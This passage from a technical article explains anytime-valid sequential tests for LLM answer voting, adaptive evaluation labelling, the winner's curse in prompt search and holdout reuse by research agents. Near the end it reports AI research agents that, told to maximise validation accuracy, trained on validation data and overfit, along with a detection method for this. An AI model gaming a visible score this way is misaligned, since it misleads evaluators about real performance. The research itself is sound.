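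For a fixed number of answers, the exact binomial test works well. With 5 answers it requires all 5 to agree, which happens 3.1% of the time when $\theta$ is exactly one half. With 20 answers it requires 15, which happens 2.1% of the time. Each test alone has a false alarm rate below 5%. But a tester who applies the test after every answer, and stops at the first success, raises a false alarm if any of the tests does. At $\theta=1/2$ the probability of a false alarm within the first 20 answers is 9.9%, and it keeps growing with more answers.

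In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how the false alarm rate grows when a two-sided 5% test on normally distributed measurements is repeated after each new batch of data. The rate is 14% with 5 tests, 19% with 10, 25% with 20 and 37% with 100. With unlimited tests a false alarm is certain, because the distance between the running average and its true value, measured in standard errors, eventually exceeds any fixed limit.

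### Evidence as winnings from a bet

The remedy is to measure evidence by the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets against the null hypothesis. She starts with 1 unit. Before each answer she stakes half of her wealth, at even odds, on agreement with the candidate. An agreement multiplies her wealth by 1.5 and a disagreement multiplies it by 0.5, so the expected multiplier is

$$1.5\,\theta+0.5\,(1-\theta)=0.5+\theta$$

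If $\theta=1/2$ the bet is fair, and if $\theta$ is smaller the bet is unfavourable. So under the null hypothesis, her expected wealth after the next answer, given everything so far, is at most her present wealth. A process with this property is called a supermartingale, and it is also a martingale if the expected next value always equals the present one.

A gambler facing such bets may get lucky, but she seldom gets rich. Ville proved in 1939 that a non-negative supermartingale $M_t$ starting at 1 satisfies

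$$P(M_t\ge u\text{ for some }t)\le\frac{1}{u}$$

To see why, suppose the gambler stops betting as soon as her wealth reaches $u$. Her expected wealth after $n$ answers is still at most 1, since declining to bet cannot raise it. If her wealth has reached $u$ by then, she holds at least $u$, and otherwise she holds at least 0. The probability that she has reached $u$ by answer $n$ is therefore at most $1/u$. This is true for every $n$, so the probability that she ever reaches $u$ is also at most $1/u$.

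For a false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is $u=20$. Seven straight agreements bring the gambler's wealth to 17.1, and an eighth brings it past the threshold to 25.6. With one disagreement she needs ten agreements, since nine leave her at 19.2 and the tenth takes her to 28.8. With two disagreements she needs eleven agreements, and with three she needs thirteen. The tester may look after every answer, give up when the wealth looks too low to reach 20, or collect more answers the next day, all without raising the false alarm rate above 5%.

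At $\theta=1/2$, the true false alarm rate of this test is between 3.3% and 5%. The wealth shrinks to zero on paths that never reach 20, so its entire expected value of 1 comes from the paths that do. On those paths, the wealth is between 20 and 30 when it first reaches or passes 20.

The stake affects how quickly the test detects a real majority. Half of one's wealth is far too much for a close contest. If $\theta=0.6$, the logarithm of the wealth changes on average by $0.6\ln 1.5+0.4\ln 0.5\approx-0.03$ per answer, so the gambler goes broke in the long run although the null hypothesis is false. The half stake is reliable only for majorities above about 63%. The fastest growth comes from staking a fraction $2\theta-1$, a rule known as the Kelly bet. Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that, for small error rates $\alpha$,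 bets that approach this rule need about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\theta\ln 2\theta+(1-\theta)\ln 2(1-\theta)}$$

answers. At $\alpha=0.05$ this is roughly 8 answers for $\theta=0.9$, 36 for $\theta=0.7$ and 149 for $\theta=0.6$.

Nobody knows $\theta$, so the gambler can divide her initial unit among several stakes. This is allowed because an average of supermartingales is also a supermartingale. She can also adjust the stake as answers come in, provided she fixes each stake before seeing the answer it concerns. Statisticians call such a stake predictable.

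Her wealth is an e-process, a non-negative running measure of evidence whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 no matter what rule decides when to stop. Every non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 is an e-process, but an e-process need not be a supermartingale. It may be expected to rise at some steps, as long as no stopping rule makes its expected value exceed 1.

The same idea yields intervals. For every $v$ between 0 and 1, a separate gambler bets against the hypothesis "$\theta$ is at most $v$". If she stakes half of her wealth at odds that are fair when $\theta=v$, an agreement multiplies it by $(1+v)/(2v)$ and a disagreement halves it. The range at any moment contains only the values of $v$ whose gamblers have never reached 20 units. It excludes the true $\theta$ only if the gambler betting against that value has reached 20, and Ville's inequality limits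 the probability of this to 5%. The successive ranges form a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with at least 95% probability, all contain the true $\theta$. The lower end of the range is 52% after eight straight agreements and 76% after twenty. A test planned for exactly twenty answers would give 86%, and the bound here is lower partly because it remains valid when results are checked after every answer.

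### Wald's test

Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, predates these bets. It compares two fully specified hypotheses, say $\theta=1/2$ and $\theta=3/4$. After each answer, the tester multiplies a running ratio by the answer's probability under the second hypothesis divided by its probability under the first. An agreement multiplies the ratio by $0.75/0.5=1.5$ and a disagreement by $0.25/0.5=0.5$, so the ratio equals the wealth of the gambler who stakes half of their current wealth on each answer.

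Wald's test adds a second way to stop. For a 5% risk of wrongly choosing 3/4 and a 20% risk of wrongly choosing 1/2, the tester accepts 3/4 once the ratio reaches $0.80/0.05=16$, and accepts 1/2 once it falls to $0.20/0.95\approx0.21$. A run starting with seven agreements leads the tester to accept 3/4, and one starting with three disagreements leads the tester to accept 1/2. The upper boundary can be lower than 20 because a run that reaches the lower boundary ends there and can't climb back. Both boundaries are approximations that ignore how far the ratio jumps past them. If one of the two hypotheses is true, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

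In exchange, the tester commits to the two values in advance and accepts the first decision as final. The gambler's 5% guarantee holds for every $\theta$ up to one half, and she uses 3/4 only to set the size of her stake.

Singh and Chowdhury apply Wald's test to voting and list several reasons why its guarantee then fails. One is that they check the ratio after every response, but this is not a problem, because Wald designed the test for that use. Their other reasons are sound. Their rule uses four initial responses to identify a leading answer and estimate the two hypothetical probabilities. If another answer takes the lead, the rule restarts with new estimates. The hypotheses therefore depend on the data and change during the run, and each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

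### Answers that nobody listed in advance

All of this requires a candidate answer chosen in advance, which a pilot sample can supply. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, draw ten answers to each question, name the most frequent one as the candidate, and bet only on the next twenty answers. Free-text questions are also harder because the most probable answer may have a probability well below one half, and an answer more probable than the candidate may not have appeared yet.

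The method in *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, May 2026) handles both. It tests whether a target answer fixed in advance is the model's single most probable answer, and it divides the permitted error $\varepsilon$ into three equal parts.

The first part covers a bet between the target and a rival. The wealth grows by a factor $1+\lambda$ when the target appears, shrinks by a factor $1-\lambda$ when the rival appears, and otherwise stays the same. It has to reach $3/\varepsilon$, which is 60 for $\varepsilon=0.05$. CITE checks only the bet against the runner-up, because every other observed answer has fewer votes, so the wealth against it is at least as large. If the target is not the most probable answer, some rival is at least as probable. Once that rival has appeared, a false certificate requires the wealth against it to have reached 60 too, and by Ville's inequality the probability of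 this is at most $1/60$.

The other two parts deal with a rival that has not appeared. CITE computes a lower limit $L_t$ for the target's probability from a confidence sequence, and an upper limit $U_t$ for the probability of any unseen answer:

$$U_t=\min\Big\{u:\ \frac{(1-u)^t}{u}\le\frac{\varepsilon}{3}\Big\}$$

An answer with probability $u$ remains unseen after $t$ draws with probability $(1-u)^t$. Dividing this by $u$ gives each possible answer a share of the error budget in proportion to its probability. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the shares together cannot exceed the budget, however many answers there are. An unseen answer could still have a probability of up to 35% after 12 draws and 6.6% after 100. CITE certifies the target when the wealth has reached 60 and $L_t$ exceeds $U_t$.

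Ota and colleagues tested this on two open models, Qwen3-30B and gpt-oss-20b, using competition mathematics, science olympiad problems and decisions from emergency-room records. To measure false certificates, they set the target to the second most frequent answer. The highest rate for any method, problem and sample size was 5.2%, which is compatible with the 5% limit given how many combinations they tried. Outside one pairing of model and task, the rate never exceeded 1.2%. Certification required few answers when the model's answers were concentrated. On the emergency-room task with Qwen3-30B, CITE certified at least 98% of the time, after about 12 answers on average. A fixed-sample test that corrected for the number of possible answers certified only 11% of the time, even with 256 or more answers.

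CITE's advantage over an earlier sequential method, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's Martingale Majority Certificate (October 2025), is largest when answers are scattered. The older method tracks whichever answer currently leads, so it needs no target, but it requires the leader to have more votes than all answers other than the runner-up combined. An answer with 20% of the votes and a long tail of rivals cannot meet that condition. In a simulation meant to resemble language-model answers, CITE certified the target 93% of the time within 512 draws, while the older method managed at most 0.2% within 2,048. On the olympiad problems, where gpt-oss-20b gave about 250 distinct answers per problem, CITE certified about twice as often. Neither method did well when the two leading answers were nearly tied. How to choose CITE's target from the data without losing efficiency is still an open problem.

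Singh and Chowdhury's main proposal, from November 2026, gives every answer its own gambler, who starts when that answer first appears, so the test doesn't need a named target. The $j$-th answer to appear needs a wealth of $j(j+1)/\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.1$ the thresholds are 20 for the first answer, 60 for the second and 120 for the third. The corresponding error probabilities add up to at most $\alpha$, however many answers the model produces. The test certifies an answer only if it has an absolute majority. A reward model, a separate model that scores the quality of responses, helps set the stakes. Bad scores slow the test down but cannot invalidate it, since the stakes remain predictable.

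The small model Qwen2.5-3B drew up to 512 answers for each problem in MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The table compares four stopping rules with a vote over all 512 answers. ConSol applies Wald's test to the two leading answers and has no valid guarantee in this setting.

| Method | Average answers drawn | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted vote, no early stopping | 512 | 77.8% |
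| Singh and Chowdhury's betting test | 196 | 78.0% |
| Martingale Majority Certificate | 218 | 77.4% |
| CITE | 125 | 77.4% |
| ConSol | 12 | 74.8% |

The betting test used 62% fewer answers with no loss of accuracy. Singh and Chowdhury also report a gain of 8.2 points over taking the single response with the highest reward score, but the full vote achieves nearly all of that gain, so little of it comes from the stopping rule. ConSol got within about three points with a sixteenth of the answers. With a cap of 24, it used fewer answers than the betting test (8 against 16) and was slightly more accurate (75.4% against 74.4%). Users who care only about average accuracy per answer drawn may reasonably prefer a heuristic. The tests with guarantees are for users who need to limit how often the system wrongly declares a winner.

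The betting test stayed well within that limit. At every error level tested, it certified an answer that lacked a majority in at most 0.4% of cases, where majorities were judged by the frequencies among all 512 answers.

### A certified answer can be wrong

The guarantee concerns the model's most probable answer, which may be wrong. If the correct answer is the unique most probable one, the error of the majority vote falls exponentially as votes accumulate, as *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) sets out. If a wrong answer is the most probable, the vote converges on it just as fast. For example, if a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority vote over 101 samples is right only about 2% of the time.

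On MATH500, 94.5% of the answers that Singh and Chowdhury's test certified were correct, compared with 83.7% for CITE. But their test certified only 65% of the problems, compared with 86% for CITE. It requires an absolute majority, which leaves out problems on which the model is divided, and those tend to be hard. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that their test is better at identifying correct answers. When the test was limited to 24 answers per problem, 99.2% of certified answers were correct. A larger cap lets it certify harder problems, so the accuracy of certified answers falls even though the permitted error $\alpha$ stays the same.

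All of these voting methods also assume that the answers are i.i.d. given the prompt. Separate calls to a model usually satisfy this, but some efficient ways of sampling do not. Suppose a system generates the opening of the reasoning once and then branches into many continuations. Half of the possible openings always lead to the answer 7 and the other half to 9. The answer 7 has a probability of exactly one half over fresh runs, so a majority test should certify it at most 5% of the time. With a shared opening, the test certifies 7 half of the time because all the continuations agree. Caching by the provider has the same effect.

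Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe prove that the bet remains valid for a narrower claim, that the candidate has a majority given the opening the system drew. The bet can't reliably show that the candidate would have a majority across fresh runs. In a simulation with a correlation of only 0.09 between answers, the candidate had no majority on average, yet the test certified a majority 32% of the time.

They found a related gap between results on single questions and the model's average behaviour. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 150 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, 30 times each. The test certified a majority on 24% of the problems. It certified none of the 101 problems on which the candidate answer made up half or fewer of the later answers, so there is no sign that the individual certificates were wrong. But across all 150 problems, the candidate made up about 42% of the later answers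 on average, and the most common later answer was correct on 38% of problems. To test a claim about the model's average behaviour, the gambler has to place one bet per problem, on the average of that problem's answers, as with the repeated coding runs. When the researchers did this on resampled sets of the problems, the test never certified a majority.

### Betting on the tokens of a single answer

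*Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, October 2025) proposes a test for when to stop writing an answer, whereas the methods so far test when to stop asking for more answers. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the test compares the probability that the full model gave it with the probability from a deliberately weakened version, such as one without the retrieved documents. The logarithm of that ratio, clipped to lie between zero and a fixed cap, is the token's "lift" $X_t$. The system stops writing when an e-process built from the lifts crosses a threshold.

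Tokens depend heavily on the tokens before them, but dependence alone does no harm to a bet. Let $m_t$ be the expected value of $X_t$ given the history. A gambler whose wealth changes by the factor $1+\lambda(X_t-m_t)$ has an expected multiplier of exactly 1, however strongly the tokens depend on each other. The difficulty is that she has to know $m_t$. In the voting test the null hypothesis supplies it, since an agreement has a probability of at most one half at every draw. Nothing supplies it for the lifts, so Shihab and colleagues estimate it by a running average $\hat m_t$. The expected multiplier then becomes

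$$1+\lambda\,(m_t-\hat m_t)$$

If the estimate is consistently too low by 0.1 and $\lambda=0.5$, Ville's inequality no longer applies, because the expected wealth grows by 5% per token regardless of what the text contains. The expected wealth exceeds 20 after 62 tokens.

The guarantee therefore also requires the estimate to be predictable and never to fall below the true conditional mean by more than the method's safety margin allows. Shihab and colleagues use a more elaborate multiplier with a penalty for variance, which they inflate to create the margin. The evidence for this margin is empirical. At a target of 10%, the rate of premature stops over six benchmarks was 13.1% without inflation and 8.4% with the default setting. This is good evidence that the setting suits those benchmarks, but a tuned margin may be too small for another kind of text. The paper's proofs assume the main theorem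 and extend it to skipped tokens and restarts. The published algorithm also updates the running average with the current token before betting on that token, although the text requires the estimate from before the update.

The experiments do not test the theorem directly either. The theorem concerns how far the accumulated lift exceeds its conditional mean, but the experiments counted a stop as premature if the text was incomplete or the answer differed from the one the model reached when it kept writing. The bet itself has a deeper problem, because nobody can win steadily against the true conditional mean on any text. If the estimates were accurate and the penalty sufficient, the wealth would cross its threshold on at most 10% of texts, but only about 2% of texts in the experiments timed out. Nearly all the stops must therefore come from estimates that were too low or from some other failure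 of the assumptions. The method's 10% is a tuned figure, but the method may still be a useful heuristic, since it shortened texts by 22 to 28% compared with other stopping rules.

A fixed benchmark would avoid the estimate. One could test the hypothesis that the expected lift, given the history, never exceeds a chosen value such as 0.2. The bet would then be valid for dependent tokens, but one would instead have to explain why a lift above 0.2 means that the answer is complete.

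### Choosing which questions to label

An evaluator can sometimes make the conditional mean known by drawing questions at random. Suppose a company has the model's answers to $N$ questions and must pay to check each one. It wants to check the most informative answers first and stop once the interval for the error rate is narrow enough. This combines optional stopping with adaptive selection, and a plain average would be misleading if the company picked questions for their difficulty.

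*CELEUS* (2026), a method from June, starts with a cheap guess $g_j$ of whether the model got question $j$ wrong, for example from a smaller model. Let $\ell_j$ be 1 if the answer is in fact wrong and 0 if it is right. At step $t$ the evaluator assigns a probability $q_t(j)$ to every unchecked question, using all results so far, and draws one question $i$ accordingly. The draw yields the signal

$$S_t=\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{checked}}\ell_j+\sum_{\text{unchecked}}g_j\Big]+\frac{\ell_i-g_i}{N\,q_t(i)}$$

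where "checked" refers to the questions before this draw. The bracket fills the gaps with guesses, and the last term corrects them. When one averages that term over the possible draws, each $q_t(j)$ cancels and leaves the sum of all $\ell_j-g_j$ divided by $N$, which turns every guess into the true value. The expected signal, given the history, is therefore exactly the error rate of the pool, whichever questions the evaluator favours and however bad the guesses are. Good guesses only make the signal less noisy. Every unchecked question must keep some chance of selection, and CELEUS gives each at least 40% of the chance it would have under a uniform draw.

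Once the conditional mean is established, the rest of the method follows the construction described above. A gambler bets against each possible error rate in both directions, and the rates that the bets haven't ruled out form a confidence sequence. In a synthetic test with a 5% limit, CELEUS's interval missed the truth 2.1% of the time when it stopped, compared with 16.1% for an earlier adaptive method, Cer-Eval. Repeated looks may not explain all of Cer-Eval's misses, since it also used the same data to divide the questions into groups and to compute the interval.

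To reach an interval 5 percentage points wide on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, CELEUS needed a median of 3,242 labels. A standard betting method with uniform sampling, which also allows results to be checked continuously, needed 8,144. CELEUS needed 54% fewer labels than the betting method on a sentiment test and 62% fewer on a news-topic test. If the sample size is instead fixed in advance, the simple formula for an error rate always gives an interval at most 5 points wide with 1,537 randomly sampled questions.

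The guarantee covers only the interval. The point estimate that CELEUS reports with it is unbiased at any step fixed in advance, but may be biased at the step where the evaluator chose to stop. The interval for the error rate on the pool itself does not require independent questions, because the only randomness is in the evaluator's draws. To cover new questions as well, CELEUS widens the interval by an allowance that depends on the pool's size, about 0.6 points on each side for the 68,221 sentences in the sentiment test. This allowance does assume independent questions, so it would be too small for a pool in which many questions share a passage.

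## Choosing a prompt on the benchmark that reports its score

The wording of a prompt can change a model's accuracy and even its rank among other models, so developers often use a program to search for a good one. The program proposes an instruction, runs the model on benchmark questions and uses the results to decide what to try next. When the budget runs out, the developer publishes the best prompt's score, sometimes on the same questions that guided the search. Methods that allow repeated looks at the data do not correct for this reuse, because their guarantees apply to a prompt fixed in advance, and the program chose this one using the data.

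### How lucky the winner is

Suppose the search tries 100 prompts on the same 400 questions, and all of them are equally good, with a true accuracy of 70%. The standard error of one score is 2.3 percentage points. The largest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.51 standard errors above the mean, so the best score is too high by about

$$2.51\times\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{400}}\approx 5.7\text{ percentage points}$$

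The developer publishes 75.7% for a prompt that will be right 70% of the time, an overestimate statisticians call the winner's curse. The usual 95% interval gives little protection against it, because in more than nine out of ten such searches the winning prompt's whole interval lies above 70%.

The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 3.5 points with 10 prompts to 7.4 with 1,000. It is smaller if the prompts' errors are correlated, as they will be when some questions are hard under any wording. If every pair of scores has correlation $r$, the shared error raises or lowers all the scores together and doesn't affect which prompt is chosen, so the bias shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-r}$, to 4.1 points at $r=0.5$ and 1.8 points at $r=0.9$. Real differences in quality also reduce the bias, because a prompt that is clearly the best would be chosen even without a lucky score.

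Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated how this affects a comparison between two systems. Every candidate in both systems had the same true accuracy, about 59.6%, and the test had 500 questions. The best score was 1.5 points too high for the system that tried 3 candidates and 4.0 points too high for the one that tried 50. The system with 50 candidates won in 94% of trials. In a related simulation, the ordinary 95% interval around the best of 50 scores contained the true accuracy only 49.3% of the time, and every interval that missed lay entirely above it. The interval was wider than the variation in the winning score required, so it missed mainly because it was centred too high.

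### Why searching step by step can be worse

If the developer writes down all 100 prompts before the test, they can correct for picking the winner by giving each prompt a 99.95% interval, about 8 points on either side. All 100 intervals, including the winner's, will then be right together at least 95% of the time.

This correction fails if earlier scores shape later candidates. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that corrections for multiple testing need a set of hypotheses that is known and independent of the test data. In an extreme example, 100 rules each give an arbitrary but fixed answer to every possible yes-or-no question. Each rule is right half the time on new questions, but the best of the 100 will score about 56% on a given set of 400.

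A program can use the scores to reverse every rule that scored below 50%, so that each rule is right on about 52% of the test questions on average. It can then build a new rule that answers each question by majority vote of the 100 rules. A hundred independent votes that are each right 52% of the time produce a correct majority about 65% of the time, so the new rule scores about 65% on the test. With 1,000 rules, the vote scores about 90% and the best single rule scores 58%, but the vote is still right on only half of new questions.

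The program tested only 101 rules, but it used the test scores to choose the last one from $2^{100}$ possible votes. A prompt search does something similar in a milder form when it keeps every edit that raised the score and then combines those edits.

### SIREN

Zhang and colleagues propose SIREN, a method for reporting a score after such a search. The developer freezes a shortlist of $K$ prompts and sets aside a pool of $M$ questions that the search never used. SIREN then makes $R$ random splits of the pool, each into a scoring half and a held-out half. The main experiments use ten splits.

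In split $r$, let $S_{rk}$ be the accuracy of prompt $k$ on the scoring half and $T_{rk}$ its accuracy on the held-out half. The scoring half determines a weight for each prompt, and the held-out half supplies the accuracies that SIREN averages:

$$q_{rk}=\frac{e^{S_{rk}/\tau}}{\sum_{l} e^{S_{rl}/\tau}},\qquad \hat\theta=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}\sum_{k} q_{rk}\,T_{rk}$$

A prompt that does well by chance on the scoring half gets a larger weight, but that advantage does not carry over to the held-out half. The result estimates the average accuracy of a prompt picked at random with probabilities $q_{rk}$. A small $\tau$ puts most of the weight on the top-scoring prompt, and a large $\tau$ spreads the weight more evenly.

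Each question can affect the estimate directly, when it is in the held-out half, or by shifting the weights, when it is in the scoring half. SIREN uses the derivative of the weights to combine both effects into one number per question. To get an interval, it subtracts the average from each number, multiplies each result by a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and adds up the products. The spread of 2,000 such sums, suitably scaled, shows how much the estimate would vary with a different pool. This multiplier bootstrap needs no further search or new answers from the model. It assumes that the questions are independent, so a pool with several questions per passage would need a clustered version.

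The weights have to be smooth because the method relies on a derivative. If the method picked the best prompt in each split, a tiny change in the scores could change the winner, and the derivative would not capture that jump. In simulations with two nearly tied candidates, nominal 95% intervals had coverage as low as 89.8% when the method picked a single winner. With smooth weights, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%. In a broader set of simulations, with pools of 100 to 2,000 questions, coverage ranged from 93.9% to 95.9%.

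Zhang and colleagues then ran real searches on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. They used 11 open models, four search budgets and two search methods (random search and DSPy, which optimises prompts automatically), for a total of 176 combinations. The table shows the average absolute error in percentage points, first against the target SIREN estimates and then against a separate target for each method's own way of choosing a prompt.

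| Reporting method | Error against SIREN's target | Error against the method's own target |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the whole pool | 1.85 | 0.22 |
| Best prompt from one split, scored on the other half | 1.67 | 1.28 |
| The same, averaged over ten splits | 1.30 | 0.56 |
| SIREN | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The first column is weaker evidence for SIREN than it seems, because SIREN's target in these experiments is close to the plain average of the shortlist. The researchers set $\tau=1$ and measured accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, so the prompts get nearly equal weights. If one of ten prompts scores 40% and the other nine score 30%, the best gets a weight of 10.9% and each of the others 9.9%. The same target was used to check whether each method correctly showed if the search had improved on the default prompt. By that measure, using the best score led to the right conclusion in 109 of the 176 cases,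 compared with 167 for SIREN.

For Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, with random search and the smallest budget, SIREN gave 21.3%, while the best prompt scored 32.4%. Choosing the best prompt on one half of the data and testing it on the other, over repeated splits, gave 32.3%, so luck explains little of the difference. Few developers with a 32% prompt would deploy one drawn almost at random from a list that averages 21%. A smaller $\tau$, such as the 0.1 used in the simulations above, would bring the target closer to what they would do.

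The second column doesn't show how optimistic the best score was either. It treats the observed questions as the entire population, so any luck a prompt had on them counts as skill. By a rough calculation, the winner's curse would be at most about 2 percentage points for ten prompts with about 30% accuracy on the 1,251 mathematics questions. The support for SIREN's correction thus comes mainly from its theory and simulations.

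The guarantee also applies only to the shortlist from one finished search. It describes how those prompts would do on new questions, but another run of the same search might find different prompts. Zhang and colleagues examined this with one model on the law questions by running the search twice on each of five development samples. The weighted shortlist from one fixed run did 0.47 points worse than the best prompts from the repeated runs did on average, with a 95% interval from 2.98 points worse to 1.89 points better. That interval is too wide to show that the fixed run's result can stand in for the repeated-run average. Nested cross-validation evaluates the whole procedure by rerunning the search on part of the data and testing the prompt it chooses on the rest, but it needed 20 complete searches for a single model and budget.

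A developer with a separate pool can more simply let the search choose one prompt and test it once on the whole pool. The ordinary interval is then valid. SIREN is useful when the developer also needs the pool to help choose from the shortlist, or wants to compare many models and budgets on it at once.

### Fresh tests, noisy answers and silent leaderboards

A fresh test set removes the winner's curse, however the prompt was chosen. For a prompt with 70% accuracy, about 900 new questions give an interval of 3 points on either side. But the set stays fresh only until its result influences the next prompt. Getting the same precision from a fresh set at each of 100 steps would take about 90,000 questions, so researchers have looked for safe ways to reuse one set.

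Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, in which the analyst explores freely on a training set but can consult the holdout set only through a program called Thresholdout. For each candidate, the program compares the average score on the two sets. If they are close, it returns the training average. If they differ, it returns a corrected average with random noise added. The noise comes from differential privacy, which ensures that replacing any one data point would hardly change the distribution of the answers. The analyst therefore cannot learn the quirks of particular holdout questions. The majority-vote trick would fail because it depends on knowing that one rule scored 52% and another 48%, and Thresholdout would return 50% for both.

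With $n$ holdout questions, the number of queries can grow exponentially in $n$, as long as the number that reveal overfitting is at most of order $n^2$. These are only growth rates, so we can't use them to calculate how many queries 400 questions can support. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes releasing only yes-or-no answers, which allows a wider class of hypotheses but gives the analyst no estimates. Dwork and colleagues cite proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about $n^2$ adaptive queries from an adversary who knows the true distribution.

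*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) avoids that limit by guaranteeing an accurate score only for the best submission so far, rather than for every submission. The method is designed for competition leaderboards, where only each team's best result matters. The leaderboard shows a new score, rounded, only if the submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it keeps showing the old best. The guarantee holds even when submissions are fully adaptive.

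The drawback is that a larger test set is needed. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), keeping the error within $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $M/\epsilon^3$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, where $M$ is now the number of accounts a participant controls. Halving the error takes about eight times as many examples, compared with four times for an ordinary average. A participant with ten accounts can extract far more information than the organiser intended.

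A stricter version makes it easy to see why silence helps. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tell the searcher only whether each new model beat the best so far. Suppose the search may submit 50 models and must stop at the seventh improvement. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the history up to the seventh depends only on which 6 of the other 49 improved. There are about 14 million possibilities. Given the training data and random seeds, each one leads to a single model, so the models that could have been the seventh improvement form a list that exists before the test begins. The correction for fixed lists works again, and the error is at most

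$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $N$ is the length of the list, $n$ is the number of test examples and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. With 5,000 examples and a total failure chance of 5% shared equally among the seven improvements, the bound is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. If the searcher saw all 49 earlier scores exactly, the same counting argument would give about 21 points. The one-bit method is of little use on a small test, though. With 400 questions, its bound for the seventh model is about 17 points.

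### Agents that climb a visible score

AI agents that carry out machine-learning research can query a validation score hundreds of times, so they are a good test of whether such reuse matters in practice. Several groups have measured the gap between validation and test results on MLE-bench, a set of past Kaggle competitions. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) raised their agents' medal rate on a subset of MLE-bench from 39.6% to 47.7%. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in those experiments, choosing final submissions by test score instead of validation score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 points. That figure probably overstates the harm from choosing by validation score, because choosing by test score also favors submissions that scored well by luck.

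To look for the cause, Hambardzumyan and colleagues changed how the agents' solutions were evaluated. Previously, the agents divided the data and computed their own validation scores. The new version fixes one division of the data, hides the labels and scores every solution outside the agent's control. It uses one hidden set to guide the search and another to select the final submission. Without these changes, the agents' average position on the competition leaderboards stalled, at the 56.8th percentile after 24 hours and the 56.3rd after 72. With them, it rose from the 71.8th to the 76.0th.

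The separate selection set contributed little to this, because choosing the final submission on the set that had guided the search worked almost as well. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from inconsistent evaluation, such as lucky splits and faulty scoring code, rather than from agents overfitting to one set of examples. A lucky split is still an example of the winner's curse. The best score is more inflated when each solution gets its own split, because the errors are more nearly independent. Using the same split for every solution correlates the errors and reduces the bias, as in the calculation with 100 prompts.

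Bertran and colleagues found little overfitting in ordinary use. Their agents, based on Claude Opus, worked on eight tasks ranging from image classification to language modelling, for up to several hundred rounds. Validation results stayed close to results on a holdout set that the agents never saw. Replacing exact scores with the one-bit signal did not worsen results on any task. The gap between validation and holdout accuracy ranged from 0 to 1.9 points on the five classification tasks where the one-bit bound applied.

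The same agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the holdout result. Many agents had trained on the validation data. Hiding the examples therefore seems to matter more than hiding the exact scores, at least with sets this large.

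Bertran and colleagues also devised a way to detect such cases. A second agent receives a description of the winning strategy in at most 128 tokens, along with the training data but no validation data, and tries to match the result. A description that short can usually convey a good strategy, but it can't hold the peculiarities of thousands of validation examples. The second agent failed for all 38 overfitted models and for 6 of the other 64.

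How researchers report the gap matters too. *FML-bench* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, defines a signed gap that is positive when performance improves more on validation data than on test data. Its main results give only the gap's absolute size, which would also be large if the test data were easier to improve on.

### Why old benchmarks have held up

Researchers reused some image benchmarks for years, choosing new models based on earlier scores. Worst-case theory allows severe overfitting under such reuse, but Bertran and colleagues review evidence that it mostly did not happen. In 2019, Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two widely used collections of labelled images. Accuracy dropped noticeably, but models that did better on the old sets generally did better on the new ones, so the drop seemed to come more from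 differences in the images than from reuse. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

One proposed explanation is that competing models make similar mistakes, so the winner's score owes less to luck. Another is that questions with many possible answers are harder to exploit than yes-or-no questions. Bertran and colleagues favour a third, that researchers mostly choose among a few familiar strategies. In their experiments, descriptions of at most 32 tokens were enough to reproduce the agent's result at 38 of 41 checkpoints. None of these factors protects the test against someone who sets out to exploit it, as in the majority-vote example.

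This evidence supports using old benchmarks to rank models more than trusting their exact scores. Accuracy dropped on the new image sets, so a company that used the old scores to estimate its error rate would have been misled, whatever caused the drop. The evidence also comes largely from big test sets, while prompt searches often use far fewer questions, such as the 100 in Zhang and colleagues' search. With 100 questions and 50 equally good prompts at 70% accuracy, the best score would be about 10 points too high if the prompts' errors were independent, and about 7 points too high if their correlation were 0.5.

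## A retrieval system that takes several turns to answer

Some questions need more than one search. To find out where a film's director was born, a system has to find the director's name first and then look that person up. In adaptive retrieval-augmented generation, a language model searches a collection of documents, reads the results, and either answers or writes another query. ReAct, a related design, alternates written reasoning with actions such as searches. In both, later turns depend on earlier ones, so if the model takes the wrong name from the first search, the second search will be about the wrong person.

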